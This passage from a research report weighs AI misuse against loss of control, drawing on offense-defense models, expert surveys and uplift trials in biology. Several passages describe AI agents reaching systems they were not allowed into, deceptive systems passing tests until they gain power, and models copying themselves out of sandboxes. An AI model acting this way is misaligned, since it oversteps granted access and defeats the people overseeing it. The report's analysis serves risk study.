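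AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that this picture assumes AI will stay roughly as it is today. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, producing models that make today's judgments about what AI can't do irrelevant. If the group is right, a defence that works against each year's attackers might never have a full year to take effect. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation would succeed in such a world, and she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

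### When equal tools favour defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models deals with "zero-days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has found a share D/N of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have A × (1 − D/N) zero-days. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that put in equal effort, the formula gives these results:

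| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, extra effort helps the defender, because the attacker finds fewer and fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a large enough one can hold the whole front.

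They thought better automated tools for finding flaws could help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. Attackers might have little or no early advantage if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, which could happen if both sides relied on the same few AI models.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything, which they can't always do. Suppose a ship launches one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. Growth on both sides makes things worse for the ship, and with enough interceptors in the air, they would start to get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their results give no direct reason to expect defenders to gain the advantage there.

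Even for software, the model leaves out some of the defender's problems. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated security, points out that the good news for defenders also depends on companies investing in defence. If the attacker in the table finds 90 flaws while the defender still finds only 10, the attacker can expect 81 zero-days.

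Equal spending on AI may not help attackers and defenders equally either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers' AI as both strengthening their attacks and making defensive AI less effective. The second effect grows as the defender invests more in AI, so defenders who depend heavily on it can lose more when an attacker learns to get around it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict on which side has the advantage would probably not be very useful, because people define advantage in terms of spending, damage, difficulty and several other things, and because the goal is to help defenders either way. This is sensible advice for a policymaker, but someone comparing misuse with loss of control still needs some estimate of how well defences work against each kind of attack.

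### When shared knowledge favours defenders

Giving every defender a tool or a discovery often means giving it to attackers as well. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, because it feared misuse. Some critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after warning the maker. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether that argument applies to AI research.

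Their answer depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread that defence. Software favours defenders on the last two, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would not have helped either country build better shelters.

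Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. Software that detects AI-generated material helps only up to a point, since attackers can test their output against it and keep whatever gets through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They did not weigh the other benefits of open research, which may still justify publication.

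The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that defensive AI can also speed up the development of offensive capabilities. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. The premise that equal tools favour defenders is therefore most plausible for well-maintained software and much less plausible for biology and attacks on people's trust.

### Lead time and the exposure window

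Defenders can do well even with slower or weaker tools if they start early enough. Lead time is the time between when a leading developer first has a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. The exposure window is the period when attackers have the capability and most targets lack a defence. If defenders start as soon as the capability exists, the exposure window is the time they need to deploy the defence minus the lead time, or zero if the lead time is longer.

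In a hypothetical example, a developer's new model can find flaws in hospital software, and attackers get an equally capable model six months later. One group of hospitals can install the necessary protection in four months, so it is never exposed. Another group has to replace old equipment, which takes 18 months, so it is exposed for 12 months. Although both groups have the same six months' warning, only the first can rely on adaptation.

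Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. If the slow hospitals acted on a reliable forecast five months before the capability existed, their exposure would fall from 12 months to 7. If the developer instead kept its discovery secret for three months, their exposure would rise to 15.

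Lead time doesn't help defenders when an attack has no defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of someone using a fairly weak AI model to design a toxic agent that even a much better model may not be able to cure. The paper adds that a developer's lead can also disappear when performance in a field approaches its limit, because attackers' models will then be nearly as good as defenders'.

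### The lead in late 2026

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of defenders' lead time, since nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and reported that the research group Epoch AI had found an average of about four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cyber capabilities alone, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scoring highest among open-weight models.

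The estimates of the lead range from three to seven months partly because the tests measured different things. A seven-month lead instead of a three-month one would make little difference to the slow hospitals in the example, reducing their exposure from 15 months to 11. It would make more difference to the fast ones, reducing their exposure from one month to none.

The lead time could be longer than these figures, because a developer has a model before releasing it and can warn defenders then. It could be shorter, because some attackers will get a closed model to help them without waiting for an open one. Kapoor and Narayanan count paid access to closed models as well as open weights, and conclude that the public is at most a few months behind.

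The lag between open and closed models may also be shrinking. According to Mozilla, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from a gap of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may not continue, because following a leader is often easier than overtaking one, but these figures are no reason for defenders to plan for a longer lead.

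Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing such knowledge is harder to undo than some other safeguards. But removing much of a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, also makes it less useful to students and to scientists working against disease.

Governments have few easy ways to extend the lead. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The United States does restrict exports of advanced chips. Toner thinks such controls could limit how many organisations can build the huge computing clusters needed for frontier models, but can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that export controls do much less to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. To go further, governments would have to restrict open-weight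 models and access to capable closed ones, and widen the restrictions as the same capabilities became cheaper.

### Learning from survivable harm

Institutions often act only after something has gone wrong, which is a reasonable way to learn if the early failures are small. Suppose, in another invented example, that institutions must survive ten incidents before they build good defences. If each incident has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90% (0.99^10). If each has a 20% chance, it falls to about 11%.

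Learning faster helps a great deal in the dangerous case. If institutions needed only three incidents to learn, their probability of surviving long enough to do so would rise from 0.11 to about 0.51. Thorough investigations and public reports can therefore be valuable even for incidents that did little damage. The calculation also assumes that every incident is equally dangerous, but as AI gets more capable, later incidents could be worse than the ones institutions learned from.

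Trial and error can work against everyday fraud because the chance that any one case is catastrophic is far below 1%. But an engineered pandemic might be catastrophic the first time an attack succeeds. Some harms are also hard to learn from because nobody can see what caused them. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in causing harm is often much more indirect than that of smoking.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the worst case for trial and error. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would discover the same method, and nobody could remove those materials from the world. Somebody would soon destroy a city, and others would do the same.

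Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, no authority can make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that these people make up more than one in a million of the population, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

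The exposure window for Bostrom's vulnerability closes when an affordable protection appears, and never closes if no protection is possible. Lead time could be as short as hours or days, for example if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom argues that only intensive surveillance and strong global governance, set up beforehand, could protect the world against most such technologies. He admits that surveillance could help a tyrant and does not reach an overall judgement on whether it would be worth the risk. He also mentions narrower measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA.

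Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The record of successful adaptation can't settle the question, because if a technology of this kind had already appeared, there might be nobody able to study the record. The hypothesis doesn't refute the adaptation argument for ordinary attacks, but success against many of those is weak evidence of how defenders would fare against an extraordinary one.

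### Means and motive

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. Any step can take a long time. Society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

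The history of the internet is more encouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that self-spreading malware caused billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. People responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while.

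Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident about public institutions. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack the capacity to defend themselves. Protecting them would require legislation, funding, early-warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US government does badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, even if doing so protects people less.

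Defenders also differ in their motives to invest. A software company that suffers an attack may lose customers, and a bank may have to refund its clients, so both have reasons to invest early. Nobody earns much from preventing a pandemic. Governments would have to pay for defences against the rarest and worst attacks, even though the public might never notice when those defences succeed.

### When the attacker is an AI system

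Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience with technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, but none with machines smarter and more capable than humans. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, arguing that measures against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would also protect people from a misaligned system.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to show up early, because a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which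 in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. But a speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the 2% chance of an impact did until astronomers could rule it out.

Gradual trust protects people only if a system stays within the access they give it. In the Hugging Face breach, agents reached systems that nobody had let them into. A deceptive system could also pass every minor test and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem because better AI also helps detect it and researchers can examine a model's internal activity. Whether that is enough depends on how well these methods work on systems more capable than today's.

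Lead time changes most. A human attacker has to wait until a capability spreads beyond its developer, but a misaligned system has the capability from the start, so the lead time is zero. In the hospital example, the fast group would be exposed for 4 months and the slow group for 18. Delaying a model's public release would not stop a system that is already running inside the company that built it.

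Forecasts can still give defenders a head start. Shah and colleagues propose strengthening the isolated environments in which developers run models before those models become able to copy themselves out. This might also be quicker than protecting every hospital, because only a few companies train the most capable models and they control the computers involved. Defenders can also fix the attacker itself when it is an AI system, which they can't do when it is a terrorist. Shevlane and Dafoe note that fixing a technology is a key solution when it causes harm nobody intended, and that its makers can delay publication until they have fixed it.

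Having tools equal to the attacker's is a less certain advantage. Amodei has warned that defensive AI built on the same model as the attacker may have the same faults. Developers could rely on older, weaker models that they trust more, but they would lose some of the capability that was supposed to help them.

Institutions may also learn less from early incidents. Weak or careless systems will probably fail noticeably, as the agents did in July, while a system that can plan well would have reasons to avoid giving a warning. In the invented calculation, suppose the first five incidents each have a 1% chance of being catastrophic and the next five, with more capable systems, each have a 20% chance. The probability of surviving all ten is about 0.31. If institutions learned everything they needed from the first five, they would only have to survive those, with a probability of about 0.95.

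Passive loss of control would also weaken the institutions that are supposed to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues expect that people might need AI auditors because they could no longer check the work of AI decision-makers themselves. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes fields, requiring human approval, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers. A government that already depended on AI for most of its decisions might not be able to tell whether these measures were working.

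## What experts and forecasters say

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers ask people to estimate the risk. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers asked about both misuse and loss of control. Respondents ranked different threats first, and their probabilities for a "catastrophe" by 2030 range from 0.08% to 21.5%. Much of that spread comes from the questions, which define a disaster differently and cover different lengths of time.

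### The people and the questions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They estimated only the risks they knew about; 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment.

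MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording. Experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk by 2030, assuming that organisations and governments took no extra precautions against AI, and they answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

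The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predictions. One question was about a single event, and another was about the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

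*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security and, separately, estimated the probabilities of losing control of AI and of mass death.

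| Study | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
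| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operating outside human control | Within ten years |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | An AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 2050 |

### Which threat comes first

The Delphi experts put misuse slightly ahead of misalignment. These are their average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030, first with no extra precautions and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones:

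| Risk | No extra precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

A gap of four percentage points is too small to show which risk ranks higher. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The two averages also come from partly different groups of experts, because each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with.

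The categories don't separate the two threats cleanly either, so readers can't work out a total for misuse and a total for loss of control from these 24 numbers. "Dangerous capabilities", at the top of the table, covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs both there and under weapons. The weapons category also includes states' autonomous weapons programmes, which often fall outside misuse as defined earlier. Passive loss of control has its own category, "loss of human agency", separate from misalignment.

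Structural risks rank close behind. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that this risk creates others. An accident caused by a rushed release could therefore count under both competition and misalignment. "Power centralisation" is similarly broad, and includes both the kind of power grab that Amodei fears and an unfair division of AI's economic benefits.

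Even within one category, experts had different events in mind. One expert who rated misalignment expected numerous smaller harms from many narrow systems, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement. Another thought that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned model mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. The 17% is an average of these views, and perhaps few of the experts would defend it as their own estimate.

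All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so the experts showed a real preference, but most of them did not choose this risk.

The national security professionals seem far more united. When they ranked threats to the United States, 72% put "adversarial misuse", such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. The option closest to loss of control, people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, got 39%. The 72% can't be compared with the Delphi study's 26.8% because the respondents chose from a different list. It also measures how many of them consider misuse a leading threat, not how much harm they expect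 from it.

Respondents' answers changed with the subject. On military uses of AI, their top concern, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can control. That is much closer to passive loss of control than to misuse. On nuclear weapons, they most feared an accidental outcome. People whose job is to watch hostile states may think of an adversary when asked about threats to their country, but of their own side's mistakes when asked about its weapons.

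The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what would cause an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. They most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. Most cyberattacks are also deliberate, so one of the two leading causes is misuse. The other is ordinary error, not loss of control.

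Cyberattacks rank near the top in all three studies, even though the researchers asked different people different questions. That agreement is better evidence for treating cyberattacks as a priority than any single probability estimate. Where loss of control ranks depends much more on how the questions are worded.

### How bad, and by when

The median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

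The experts gave far lower figures for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people. They made these forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
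| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

One group of experts puts the probability of an AI disaster before 2050 at either 62% or between 1% and 5%, depending on how many people have to die. The threshold probably also affects how the causes rank. A software error can easily kill 50 people, but very few things could kill 800 million, and an engineered pandemic and strict loss of control are among them. The forecasts for the larger catastrophe combine every AI-related cause, so we can't tell from them which of these two the experts fear more.

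The two expert panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The forecasting panel gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens gives about 16%. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21%, to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, a year earlier and with a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 50. If both panels had meant the same thing by disaster, the worse and narrower outcome could not be more likely.

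Part of the explanation is that a Delphi "catastrophe" need not kill anyone. Severe enough damage to democracy or privacy counts, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The Delphi question also seems to let respondents add up losses over five years, whereas the forecasting panel had to imagine a single event. One Delphi expert, writing about discrimination, thought that pragmatic precautions would struggle to keep the cost below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would reach $100 billion, the financial threshold for a catastrophe, without any single dramatic event.

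### A one-in-three chance of losing control

In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, the median respondent put the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years at 33%. This doesn't mean that a third of respondents expect it to happen. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%.

The same people were much less worried about mass death. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. The rest typically gave between 1% and 5%, and a majority of all respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These answers are consistent only if many respondents think AI could operate outside human control without killing millions. Respondents may also have defined loss of control differently, which would partly explain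 the two clusters. Asking separately about Stix and colleagues' three degrees would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Just over a third of respondents said less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and almost a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit. Among the 56 people who gave definite answers on both the risk and the limit, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. This comparison is less sensitive to exaggeration than a probability estimate alone, because both answers come from the same person, but it leaves out half the sample.

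### Whether respondents expect defences to work

The Delphi experts expected precautions to help about as much against misalignment as against misuse. With precautions, their probability estimates fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, a drop of a little under half in each case. According to the adaptation argument, misuse will shrink as institutions respond, but if misuse were much more manageable than misalignment, its figure should have fallen further.

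This is weak evidence against the argument, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, so experts may have imagined different policies. One expert who rated misalignment thought that much of the reduction would come from slowing AI progress and from governments requiring basic security inside AI companies, neither of which is adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a high probability has more room to fall than a low one. They didn't ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work, both of which a funder would need to know.

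Forecasters on the other panel disagreed about one of the argument's premises, that early harms will be small enough to learn from. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

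The panel also asked indirectly about misuse of AI by governments. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The institutions that are supposed to defend people against misuse would then be committing it, a possibility the adaptation argument leaves out.

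The national security professionals are better placed to judge whether institutions have the means to respond, since many have worked in them, and their answers were not reassuring. Asked about the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." In the specialist parts of the survey, respondents were optimistic about AI for cyber defence but expected attackers to gain the advantage first. They also warned that barriers to biological misuse were falling faster than defences could improve.

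They were also split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level ability in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. Twenty-six percent thought operators would find it difficult or impossible to notice an agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, and 48% thought this would depend entirely on how people had set up the system. These problems affect defences against loss of control at least as much as defences against misuse.

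### Beliefs and frequencies

We can check a weather forecaster's 20% predictions by counting how many of those days were wet, but we have no such record for a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. They found that experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where they have past cases to start from. Slattery makes a modest claim for the results, telling Burnham that these are the risks experts consider "worth paying attention to now".

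Experts on AI risk aren't necessarily good at assigning probabilities. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and the Delphi experts rated their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. These are good reasons to suspect that the 21% and the 17% are both too high, but because they apply to both figures, they aren't reasons to change the order. Specialists aren't always more pessimistic, though, as the superforecasters' 70% for the smaller event shows.

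The national security survey has similar weaknesses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and 85% of respondents work on AI risks or opportunities. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's position doesn't show that the results are biased, but a survey with a different sponsor and a random sample would be a useful check. The forecasting panel wouldn't be a fully independent check, because two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

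The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. If those risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The experts' answers don't show which estimate is closer, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities.

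A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the researchers' forum post about the Delphi study, wondered whether AI had increased these risks or had merely become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. Most serious cyberattacks in 2029 will probably involve AI, including some that would have succeeded without it. An estimate of harm from AI-enabled attacks includes them all, but the case for worrying about misuse depends on uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what attackers could already do.

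The forecasting panel asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as those related to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related one would. Experts typically attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. But some of those who gave AI a large share did so because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe that didn't involve AI.

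All three studies also finished collecting answers before the best-known evidence on loss of control, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, was published on 21 July 2026. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, the forecasting panel closed on 10 June 2026, and the national security survey closed on 15 July. The forecasting panel surveys its members in waves, so it could repeat its questions to see whether the breach changed their minds.

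## Controlled experiments on attackers, defenders and the models themselves

Unlike a forecast, an experiment can measure what AI adds to people's abilities, by giving it to some of them and not to others. Researchers have also tested how well AI systems on their own break into simulated networks and repair software, and how often they disobey instructions. Each experiment covers only a small part of what would have to happen for a capability to lead to a disaster.

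### How an uplift trial works

People who choose to use AI for a hard task may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show what AI contributes. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI at random. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

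The comparison group needs internet access, because real attackers have it. Anthropic, explaining its own trials, wrote that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative". If the comparison group had no help at all, the measured benefit of AI would include everything participants could have found with a search engine.

The task also has to resemble what people fear. AI models do very well on written biology questions. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But an exam can't show whether a beginner could use the model's answers in a laboratory.

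### Novices in the laboratory

The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both AI and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

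For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

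| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row gives the outcome that Hong and colleagues had named in advance as the main one, and it shows no benefit from AI. But only four people in the AI group and five in the other finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been ahead, with 7.8%.

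Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial would probably have found a null result even if AI had doubled the odds of success. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The other results look better for AI. The AI group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses far more of the data.

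The trial's estimate is lower than Amodei's suggestion that mid-2025 models might double or triple the likelihood of success, though its interval includes doubling. The two figures may measure different things, since Amodei was summarising Anthropic's measurements across several areas and the trial covered a particular set of laboratory tasks.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Those who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that people may learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

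The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they had to work alone and stop after eight weeks. A determined group could take longer and recruit someone with experience.

### Why a null result with older models leaves the question open

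Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year of work. If laboratory trials are this expensive and slow, their results will nearly always apply to models that many people have already replaced.

How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. A more knowledgeable model would help them only a little if they lacked manual skill, but it could help a lot if they had followed bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

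They concentrated on choosing the right materials and method, a part of one task that participants could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had made it look as if nearly everyone had a sound plan and most failed in the lab, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones.

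Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that was bound to fail. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The 31 might not have done as well with a workable plan, since people who choose materials carefully may also be more careful in manual work. Even so, manual skill was clearly not the only obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models. The researchers tested the newer models' advice, but not people using it in a laboratory, so measuring how much more would require repeating the trial.

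### Biologists with newer models

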